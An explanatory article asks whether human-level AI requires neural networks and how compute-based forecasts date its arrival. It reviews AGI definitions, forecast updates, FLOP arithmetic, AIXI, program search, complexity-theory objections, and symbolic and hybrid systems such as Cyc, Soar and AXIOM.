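# Whether human-level AI can be built without neural networks, and what compute estimates say about when

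## The question, its terms and the steps of a forecast

Human-level AI means a computer system that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do it. Many researchers and companies use the name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, for much the same goal. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive, and some start from the human brain. They estimate how much calculation a brain performs, chart how fast computers are getting more powerful, and read off the year when computers should match the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil drew well-known charts of this kind.

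But a fast computer can't do anything clever without a suitable program. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives this as the basic objection to dating AI from hardware alone, and adds that Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized it and had further arguments to offer. Later forecasts of this kind consider more factors. They depend first on what "human level" means, and then on what kind of program one expects. Almost every leading system today is a neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths it learns from data. Some other kind of program might need far less compute (the amount of calculation a system uses or has available), or far more. The forecasts also depend on how quickly programs improve and whether the right one exists when the hardware does.

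### What counts as human level

Some forecasters fix a set of tests in advance. Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, has two questions that do this. The easier one concerns "weakly general" AI. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* lists some of its criteria, which include passing a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), scoring 90% on puzzles that take common sense to resolve an ambiguous pronoun, and matching the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The stricter question is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Its criteria, as copied on Manifold, include a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send images and audio as well as text and the judges actively try to expose the machine.

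Forecasts on one website differ by roughly three years depending on which of two sets of tests the question uses. In late October 2026, the median forecast was September 3, 2027 for the easier question and November 8, 2030 for the stricter one, with a range of March 2028 to October 2036 for the stricter question. By early December, the stricter question's median had moved earlier, to April 15, 2030.

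The median forecast for the easier question was once April 14, 2026. That date has passed, and the median is now later, even though AI improved very fast in the meantime. The forecast probably moved later because the question requires somebody to devise the system, test it and announce the result, and a company with a model that does research has little reason to enter it for a chatbot prize.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much broader test. It compares AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using test batteries that psychologists use on people. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from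 recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they would rather people reported the score for each ability than the total.

Other definitions are based on work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In aggregate, the researchers who answered its 2023 survey gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labor was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. This gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should soon be able to take over every occupation.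 Most of the gap probably reflects how people react to the wording. The answers are also unstable over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

(Money makes an even looser yardstick. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered counting a system as AGI once it can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.)

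The most demanding definitions require original work without help. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, requires a system that can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention. The nearest equivalent for science is an AI that can run AI research by itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its version of this milestone the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is reached, roughly, when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that this milestone would probably be reached in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

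Three months earlier, the most aggressive forecaster in that group had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group changed their minds mainly because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take the estimate largely on trust. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected revised dates from other forecasters that month and also included a fair number of skeptics.

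Forecasts give automated research an earlier date than a two-hour conversation test, partly because different people made the forecasts. The technology also helps explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and so reward a model for getting them right. Much of AI research is programming, so a definition based on work that computers can check may well be met years before one based on everything people do.

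### Where AI stood in December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models on an independent index of general ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before the release, the model solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch, and took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check each step. It can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and direct more than a thousand copies of itself. The scores listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* include 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, 89.3% on a test of operating a computer, and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses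 real freelance projects. The previous version scored 17.9% on that index. These abilities go far beyond the exam questions in the easier Metaculus set, though the forecasters there still expect to wait for a system that formally passes everything in it. Judging by the freelance projects, the model falls short of doing most jobs, and it is well short of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. AI now produces new scientific results, which satisfies a definition that requires only discoveries, but not one that requires a whole research program, or a billion-dollar company, without human intervention.

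### Neural networks, and what "non-neural" can mean

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight (the strength of that input's connection), adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The output goes on to other units. Large networks stack many layers of units and have billions of weights or more, which are not set by hand.

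Training finds the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, currently 0.5, and that for an input of 2 the correct answer is 3. The output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the weight, 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The slope is negative, so a larger weight would reduce the error. Training therefore increases the weight by a tenth of the slope's size, from 0.5 to 1.3. The output becomes 2.6 and the squared error drops to 0.16. A language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, starts out learning in the same way, except that the input is a stretch of text, the correct answer is the next word or piece of a word, and every step adjusts all the weights together. Training networks of many layers like this is usually called "deep learning".

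"AI without neural networks" can mean largely unrelated things. Literally, it means a system that contains no neural network. Such a system stores its knowledge as rules, logical statements, ordinary program code or explicit probability models, which people write or another program finds by searching. Tax software and route planners are examples. If human-level AI took this form, the compute that neural networks use would be a poor guide to how much it needs.

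Often, however, the speaker only wants to add something to a network. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero combined a neural network that suggested moves and rated positions with a search through possible continuations. A language model that writes proofs for a separate proof checker is also a hybrid in this sense. The forecaster still has to count the compute for training the network (AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself) and then add the compute for the search.

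Byrnes instead expects a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and unlike anything in today's language models. Such an algorithm might well consist of simple units with learned connections, which would make it a neural network by the definition used here, but not one that any lab currently knows how to build. He argues that the brain shows such an algorithm is possible, since one design, compact enough to fit in a fairly small genome, has allowed humans to develop farming, physics and rocketry. From this and his views on what the brain computes, he guesses that a single consumer gaming chip could both train and run a human-level system. He also concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works and that existing simulations of it are toy models. If his guess is even roughly right, trends in the training of language models have almost no bearing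 on when human-level AI arrives.

### Counting computation

The standard unit of computation is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP is an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a speed. Forecasters write these large quantities as powers of ten, so 1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

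In 2020 Carlsmith estimated that the V100, an AI chip that cost about $10,000, performs roughly 1e14 FLOP/s, and that the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs 4e17. A person doing one sum per second on a pocket calculator, without stopping, would need about three million years to do what the V100 does in one second.

Training a system usually takes far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, a network that recognizes what is in a photograph, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image, but its training took about 1e19, a billion times as much. At full speed, a V100 could classify 10,000 images a second but would need 100,000 seconds, a little over a day, to do the training.

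For human-level AI, running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate the finished system at human speed. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. Ten V100s supply that for $100,000 at 2020 prices, but no human-level AI followed, because nobody had the software. A forecast should therefore also consider training compute, the total FLOP used to produce the finished system by learning. Training turns compute and data into software that people would not otherwise know how to write, so training compute measures at least part of the difficulty that the old hardware charts left out.

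The machines used to train a human-level system could run many copies of it as soon as training ends. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 1e27 FLOP and the system's makers want it done in 100 days. They need machines that deliver about 1.2e20 FLOP/s. If the finished system runs on 1e15 FLOP/s, those machines can run more than 100,000 copies at once.

Estimates in FLOP/s count only arithmetic and assume that everything else, including memory and communication, is in adequate supply. Carlsmith notes that memory and communication are often the tighter limit in practice, because a chip sits idle when it cannot store the data it needs or fetch it fast enough. One researcher who simulated a brain could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

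### The steps of a forecast

With these terms a forecast of this family comes down to five judgments, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Choose the target: which definition of human level, and what would count as meeting it.
2. Decide which architectures could get there, whether neural, hybrid or something else.
3. Estimate the compute such a system would need, first to run and then to train.
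4. Project how much compute people will be able to buy each year, and how fast better methods will reduce the amount required.
5. Allow for the chance that the right software arrives after the hardware is ready.

The third and fourth judgments can be combined in a formula. Let R be the training compute required with the methods of some base year, C(t) the most compute anyone can afford to use for one training run in year t, and A(t) the factor by which better methods have cut the requirement since the base year. Forecasters call C(t) × A(t) effective compute, and the hardware is ready in the first year when it is at least R. If R is a thousand times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is three years; if R is a million times today's level, the wait is six. An error of three orders of magnitude in R, which is quite possible when the estimate starts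 from a guess about the brain, therefore shifts the forecast by only three years at that pace, but by much more if growth slows.

R can also be estimated without biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute required for an "Automated Coder" (an AI that its maker would rather keep than its human software engineers) by extrapolating from how much AI already speeds up those engineers. This approach assumes that today's kind of system will reach that level with more compute and better methods. Byrnes thinks it never will. Refining the growth rates cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns the second judgment, about which architectures can reach human level at all.

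## Deciding whether neural networks are necessary in principle

Byrnes and the forecasters he disagrees with all expect human-level AI to be something like a neural network. A forecaster also has to decide how seriously to take other kinds of program, which could reach human level in principle. The usual argument that they could comes from the theory of computation.

### The argument from computability

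The theory's basic device is the Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. A process is computable if some Turing machine can calculate it.

1. The brain's intellectual work is a physical process, and that process is computable to whatever accuracy the work requires.
2. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time.
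3. Systems of rules, logic languages and ordinary programming languages are all general-purpose in this sense.
4. Therefore a program in any of them could do the brain's intellectual work.

The claim that physics is computable is a conjecture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely accepted but notes that the physicist Roger Penrose disagrees. He thinks that consciousness may depend on physics no computer can calculate. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg calls the conjecture "hard to evaluate" in *Solomonoff induction* (2026). This doubt gives little reason to prefer neural networks, because they also run on ordinary computers and would fail along with other programs if Penrose is right.

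The claim about general-purpose computers is a theorem, but it assumes unlimited memory and time. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. Such an ant could perhaps understand human civilization, but no ant has ever had those resources.

The argument applies most obviously to a program that simulates the brain neuron by neuron, written as a very long list of rules. That program would be a neural network in unfamiliar notation. But the argument also applies to programs with nothing like a neuron in them, such as a table that lists a sensible human reply to every possible message of 1,000 characters. The table would reply as well as a person without doing any reasoning, but nobody could ever build it. With 26 letters and a space, it would need 27^1000 entries, or about 1e1431, whereas the observable universe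 contains roughly 1e80 atoms.

So the argument leaves open what resources a non-neural program would need and how anyone would find it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" on this gap between principle and practice in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024).

The brain is some evidence that neural designs can work in practice. It is a network of cells with adjustable connections that produces human-level intelligence, fits inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and evolution found the design by trial and error. There is no such example for systems built on rules and logic. This should count for something in a forecast, though perhaps not a great deal, because evolution builds everything out of cells and so never tried the alternatives. The brain is also an imperfect stand-in for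 today's artificial networks, whose units are much simpler than neurons.

*My argument against AGI*, a forum post responding to a prize contest on AI forecasts, goes further and rejects the step from "the brain is a neural network" to "neural networks are the best bet". Language models write correct Python, a programming language defined by an explicit grammar, so a network's success at a task reveals little about how the task works or how people do it. This is a fair objection to the view that artificial networks succeed because they resemble brains, but it doesn't affect the existence proof, which depends only on what brains can do.

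### Two easy routes to a non-neural system

If a lab trained a human-level neural network, a programmer could rewrite it as ordinary code, because every step it performs is simple arithmetic. The one-weight network from the previous section would become a single line that multiplies the input by 1.3. A network with a trillion weights would become a program of something like a trillion lines that gives the same answers, but nobody could write it until somebody had trained the network. So "non-neural" can't just mean "written as ordinary code". It has to depend on where the system's knowledge is stored, and this program's knowledge would still be in the learned weights.

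A more interesting route is to have a neural AI write the program. AI already handles large programs. Genewein and colleagues mention that it was used to convert Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. But the old code specified what the new code had to do, and engineers could test one against the other. Nobody has a specification like that for human-level intelligence.

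If an AI wrote a program that reasoned at human level without any learned weights, it would prove that the finished system doesn't need a neural network. The program might also run on far less compute. But this would not prove that people could have built it without using neural networks along the way, and the compute used to train the AI that wrote it would still count toward the total. If only an AI already at human level can write such a program, the non-neural system would come second, and the forecast date for human-level AI would not change.

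### AIXI, an ideal with no network in it

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a precise description of a general intelligence that does not involve neural networks. It combines a method of prediction with a method of planning.

The prediction method is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It starts with every program that could be producing the data and discards those whose output contradicts the data so far. It then predicts what comes next by a weighted vote of the remaining programs, in which each program q has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Short programs dominate the vote, since a 10-bit program has about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one.

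In AIXI, each program is a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and rewards. If the agent looks only one step ahead, the score of an action a is

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × r(q, a),

where the sum runs over all programs that fit the history and r(q, a) is the reward that program q would return for a. The agent takes the action with the highest score. Suppose only two programs were left. The shorter, at 10 bits, gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right; the other, at 12 bits, gives nothing for left and 3 for right. Left scores 1/1024, or 4/4096, and right scores 3/4096, so the agent goes left. To look further ahead, it averages over what the environment might return at each step and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step too.

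AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Another agent may do better in any particular environment.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because some programs never finish and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, building on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that better engineering can't get around the problem. For any computable predictor of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down whichever digit it rates as less likely (either one, if they tie). A computer can produce this sequence because it can run the predictor. But the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so it never learns the pattern. Every predictor that runs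 on a real machine, including a neural network, therefore fails to learn some computable patterns.

Computable approximations of AIXI exist, but they are either far too slow to use or limited to narrow tasks. One version, AIXItl, runs every program up to a fixed length for a fixed time before each move. With a limit of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are 1.3e30 programs. A machine that ran 1e15 of them per second would need 40 million years per move.

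Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built a practical agent by giving up most of AIXI's generality. They replaced the set of all programs with a limited family of models that predict the next bit from a few dozen recent ones, and they sampled possible futures rather than working through every one. Their agent learned several small games without being told the rules. It needed 500,000 turns of experience, and about four seconds of search per move on an eight-core workstation, to play tic-tac-toe nearly optimally against an opponent that moved at random. In a version of Pac-Man with restricted vision, it learned to avoid walls and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when it could eat them. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the same agent to cope with real images or sound.

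The best practical approximation to this ideal may be a neural network. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a huge network to predict internet text approximates Solomonoff's predictor with limited resources. AIXI would then partly justify neural networks rather than be an alternative to them. Sterkenburg is more skeptical that the predictor is a useful ideal at all. Any approximation has to stop calculating at some point, and if a computable rule decides when, the result is no longer universal. The predictions also depend on the programming language used to measure program length.

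### Searching for a program directly

AIXI considers all programs at once, but an engineer needs to find only one that works well. Program synthesis searches automatically for a program that matches given examples or meets a specification. Suppose the language has 30 primitives (basic instructions such as "add" or "compare") and the program is 20 steps long. There are 30^20 candidates, or about 3.5e29. Testing them all at 1e15 per second would take about 11 million years.

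That speed is generous, because even if each test took only 1,000 operations, the machine would need 1e18 FLOP/s, two and a half times what the Fugaku supercomputer delivers. Programs of 10 steps would take only 0.6 seconds, but each extra step multiplies the work by 30, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle programs only two steps longer. Even a 20-step program is far shorter than Bun, which has half a million lines.

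The space of possible neural networks is just as large. If a network has 20 weights and each can take 30 values, there are again 3.5e29 settings. Training avoids trying them one by one by using gradient descent, which follows the slope of the error, as in the one-weight example earlier. One calculation gives the slope for every weight, so each step can improve all 20 together. This calculation takes roughly three times as much compute as running the network once. Gradient descent works because a small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the error, so even a bad network helps locate a better one. Programs mostly lack this property. Changing one instruction in a sorting program will probably stop it from sorting, and a program one instruction away from perfect can score no better than a random one. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best weights, and it typically needs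 a great many examples, but in practice it finds good settings for networks with billions of weights.

Program search can make up much of the difference if it is guided. Suppose a guide uses the examples to narrow the choice at each step from 30 instructions to 3. For a program of 20 instructions, that leaves 3^20 candidates, about 3.5 billion, and a machine testing only a million per second would finish within an hour.

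Reusable subprograms also help. If the 20 steps fall into four blocks of five, and each block solves an easier problem by itself, then finding all four takes at most 4 × 30^5 tests, or about 97 million. After that, each block counts as a single instruction.

A prior, which ranks programs by plausibility before any testing, can save as much. If it gives the right instruction a probability of one half at every step, the whole program has a probability of one in 2^20. A search that tries the most likely programs first will then find it within about a million attempts.

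All these savings require knowledge. For a narrow field, people can write the guide or choose the easier problems by hand. For something as broad as human intellectual work, the obvious source of that knowledge is a trained neural network, which makes the system a hybrid and adds the training compute back into the estimate.

### Objections from complexity theory

Perhaps no method of search or learning could be good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is computation, but argue that finding that computation by learning from data is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems that stays fast in the worst case as the problems get larger. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She needs only to produce, with reasonable probability, a program that matches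 human behavior slightly better than chance. They prove that a fast method for her problem would also give a fast way to tell whether some short program predicts a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than chance, which is known to be intractable. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys". Since the theorem covers every learning method, it would rule out learned non-neural systems too.

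Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof wrongly assumes human behavior could follow any pattern that a fast program can generate, including patterns nobody could learn, such as the output of an encryption function. The proof would work equally well if "human behavior" were replaced with "photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labeled pictures, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. They could do so because photographs have a lot of structure and the networks had built-in assumptions that suited it.

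This reply succeeds, but it shows only that the theorem doesn't rule out human-level AI, not that anyone can learn it from data. The theorem is also harder to use as a guide to forecasts because Dr. Ingenia has to imitate how people behave, whereas human-level AI has to do their work, which a machine might do without behaving much like a person.

The technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold have raised a looser objection. In Gwern's reconstruction, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so any agent can solve only small cases. A smarter agent would solve slightly larger cases and gain slightly more from them, but these gains would have small long-term effects, so even very capable AI would change little.

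Gwern disputes every step. Worst-case hardness usually concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but computers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Small advantages also add up. A chess program that wins 94% of its games against the best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess and Go are hard in much the same sense as the mathematics that Myhrvold expected to keep people employed, and computers already beat everyone at both games. AI has since begun to do mathematics too, with a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers.

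Naam and Myhrvold were mostly arguing about how much AI could change the world, not whether it can reach human level. Complexity theory gives little support to either side of the second question, because its limits apply to brains as much as to machines, and people do intellectual work despite them.

### Whether thought needs symbols

Some researchers have thought that intelligence requires symbols, and that a plain neural network is therefore the wrong place to start. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into structures such as sentences or equations, and creates, copies and changes those structures. According to the hypothesis, any such system can be generally intelligent if it is large enough and suitably organized, and anything generally intelligent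 must be one. Simon had predicted in 1957 that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

The claim that symbols are enough adds little to the computability argument, because every general-purpose computer is a symbol system. Like that argument, it leaves out how much computation would be needed. Whether symbols are necessary depends on what counts as a symbol. If the brain counts as a symbol system because its activity can be described in symbols, an artificial neural network may count too, and the hypothesis rules nothing out. If only explicit symbols count, someone needs to show that the brain contains them.

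In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued more specifically that a network either implements a symbol system or falls short of human thought. Anyone who can understand "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary", and people can understand an endless number of new sentences. This makes sense if thinking combines reusable symbols according to rules. A network that had only learned associations might understand one of the sentences about Mary and John but not the other.

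The best reply is that language models now write long programs and formal proofs, where one misplaced symbol can ruin the whole thing, although nobody built a symbol system into them. Training may have produced an equivalent inside them, which would be consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's view but would also mean that engineers don't have to design it. *My argument against AGI* counters that networks mimic symbolic systems only when they have plenty of examples, and that they struggle with planning. The claim about planning is much less convincing now that models work on loosely defined engineering problems for days, though Genewein and colleagues still list robust planning among the weaknesses of current models. One commenter on the post reasonably asked why the success of systems that combine networks with symbols should make anyone expect AGI not to happen. If networks do need a symbolic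 part, engineers can add one.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he finds that researchers made progress at first by building in what they knew, but then stalled and were overtaken by others using simpler methods and much more compute.

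Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. People often read it as a case for neural networks, though some of its examples don't use them. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and the statistical speech recognizers that displaced hand-built ones used hidden Markov models, which are explicit probability models with no neural network. The essay's lesson therefore counts heavily against a human-level system whose knowledge people type in by hand, but it is hardly an argument against a system that finds its own programs.

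It is less clear how far the lesson extends, and DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems it holds for. Sutton's cases mostly have a clear measure of success and either plentiful data or a game that a program can play against itself. Where neither exists, built-in knowledge may stay useful for much longer. Sutton concedes that even in vision, modern networks keep convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. Convolution is a human idea about how images work, and Guerzhoy credits it with much of the early success on ImageNet.

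A non-neural design can include human ideas, but it must keep improving as compute grows. Blind program search technically meets that condition, but each additional step multiplies the compute required by 30.

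## Judging what non-neural and hybrid systems have achieved

An alternative to neural networks should change a forecast only if someone has shown that it works or is at least making progress. Researchers have built many such alternatives since the 1950s and often made large claims for them, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each.

1. Does the system learn, or did people build in what it knows? If they built it in, every new subject costs more human labor.
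2. Does the same system work in unrelated domains, without new code or settings for each?
3. Does it get better with more compute? If not, projections of future hardware have no bearing on it.
4. Did anyone compare it with a strong neural network at equal cost? An expensive program that beats a cheap network may only have had a bigger budget.

Neural networks don't fully pass the first test either, since language models learn from text that people wrote. The fourth test is most often missing from publicity. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI contests on visual puzzles, warns that companies' self-reported scores are often based on different puzzles and ways of prompting the model, so they can't be compared directly. Its *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task.

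### Cyc and knowledge entered by hand

Cyc is probably the most determined attempt to write down common sense. The computer scientist Doug Lenat started it in 1984 and later ran it through his company, Cycorp. People enter facts and rules in a logical language called CycL, and an inference engine draws conclusions from them. In an example from Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, Cyc is given the rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. It can then infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile.

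By late 2025 Cyc held more than 25 million of these axioms, an average of about 1,700 a day since the project began. It does reasonably well on the second test because it covers a wide range of everyday subjects, but it fails the first almost by definition. It also fails the third, because a faster computer lets the inference engine follow longer chains of rules but doesn't add any rules. Long chains are unreliable because common-sense rules have many exceptions. If each rule holds 95% of the time and the exceptions are independent, ten rules all hold only about 60% of the time. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

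A language model could perhaps take over the work of entering knowledge into Cyc. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a test in which GPT-3, an early language model, translated into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object. That result is out of date, since models now write long formal proofs that a single mistake of this kind would invalidate. But a model that can translate any sentence into logic already has much of the common sense that Cyc's staff spent decades entering, so it is less clear what Cyc would add.

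### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a set of memories and processing steps meant to stay the same across tasks. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on one of the best known, Soar, in the early 1980s. Soar keeps a description of the current situation in a working memory. If-then rules that match the description propose actions, and Soar picks one. When the rules don't settle the choice, Soar treats it as a new problem, solves it and stores the answer as a new rule. For example, a robot running Soar might face two doors and have no rule for choosing between them. It simulates going through each, finds that the left one leads to the exit, and stores a rule to go left.

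ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, has a similar structure but aims to match how people perform, including how long they take. Each fact in its memory has an activation that depends on how recently and how often ACT-R has used it:

B = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …),

where each t is the time in seconds since one use of the fact. For a fact used 4 seconds and 100 seconds ago, the sum in the brackets is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. For a fact used only once, 100 seconds ago, it is 0.1. In the simplest version of the theory, recall time is inversely proportional to this sum, so ACT-R should recall the first fact six times as fast.

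Equations like this fit a good deal of data from experiments on memory. Both architectures are general, but their weakness as routes to human-level AI is that somebody has to supply the knowledge for each task, usually as hand-written rules. Soar mostly learns to do quickly what it can already work out slowly. In the 1990s it flew simulated military aircraft in training exercises, but it relied on thousands of rules that its developers had written for the purpose, and more compute would not have taught it to do anything else.

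The basic design of these older architectures has lasted better than their rules. In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed describing language-model agents in the same terms, with a working memory, long-term memories and a repeated cycle of choosing and acting. The language model supplies the knowledge that people used to write by hand.

OpenCog Hyperon, a project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is more ambitious. It stores knowledge in a large graph, which programs written in its own language, MeTTa, can read and rewrite. Logical reasoning, evolutionary program search and neural networks are all meant to work on this graph, so Hyperon is a hybrid rather than an alternative to neural networks. In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues described software and plans, but did not report a general agent that had beaten a strong neural baseline. Hyperon may work, but it gives forecasters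 very little evidence and no trend to extrapolate.

### AXIOM against neural networks

AXIOM comes much closer to passing the tests. It learned to play simple video games from pixels without a neural network or gradient descent. Conor Heins and colleagues, mostly at the Canadian company VERSES AI, described it in *AXIOM* (2025) and compared it with two good neural systems.

AXIOM is an explicit probability model made of four parts. One groups the pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects by color and shape into types. The third holds a collection of simple motions, such as falling or moving left, each of which is a linear rule:

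next state = D × current state + b,

where D and b are numbers that AXIOM learns. For a ball at height 50 that falls 3 units per frame, the rule for falling gives 47. The last part predicts which motion comes next and whether a reward comes with it, given the player's action and the distance to the nearest object. That is how AXIOM can learn that a ball bounces when it meets a paddle.

During play, AXIOM adds a component to a part of its model if nothing already there explains a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, it looks for components that it can merge without losing useful predictions. For example, if the player lost a point each time a ball hit the floor in several different places, merging can produce a general rule that a ball hitting the floor anywhere loses a point. To choose a move, AXIOM simulates up to 512 sequences of actions, each 32 steps long, and favors those likely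 to bring reward or provide new information.

The two neural competitors were DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, and BBF, which learns the value of actions directly. Each system played each of ten games for 10,000 steps. The table gives the total reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
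| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the highest average in six games, tied for the highest in two, and came last in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues write that it did as well or better in every game, which their own table contradicts. Still, its leads in Gold and Hunt are very large, and they reflect a real ability to learn from less experience. In Hunt, BBF needed 100,000 steps to match what AXIOM achieved in 10,000.

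(Scores can mislead in smaller ways too. The best result in Cross, a game about crossing a busy road, was −7. It came from a version of AXIOM without the bonus for learning, which hit a few cars and then stopped trying to cross.)

AXIOM took about 30 minutes for a full run on one A100 chip, the same as BBF, while DreamerV3 took two and a half hours. AXIOM had at most 1.6 million parameters (the numbers a system learns), compared with DreamerV3's 420 million. VERSES AI (2025) announced that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3 and learned 39 times faster. The 39-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's timings, which show AXIOM completing a full run five times faster.

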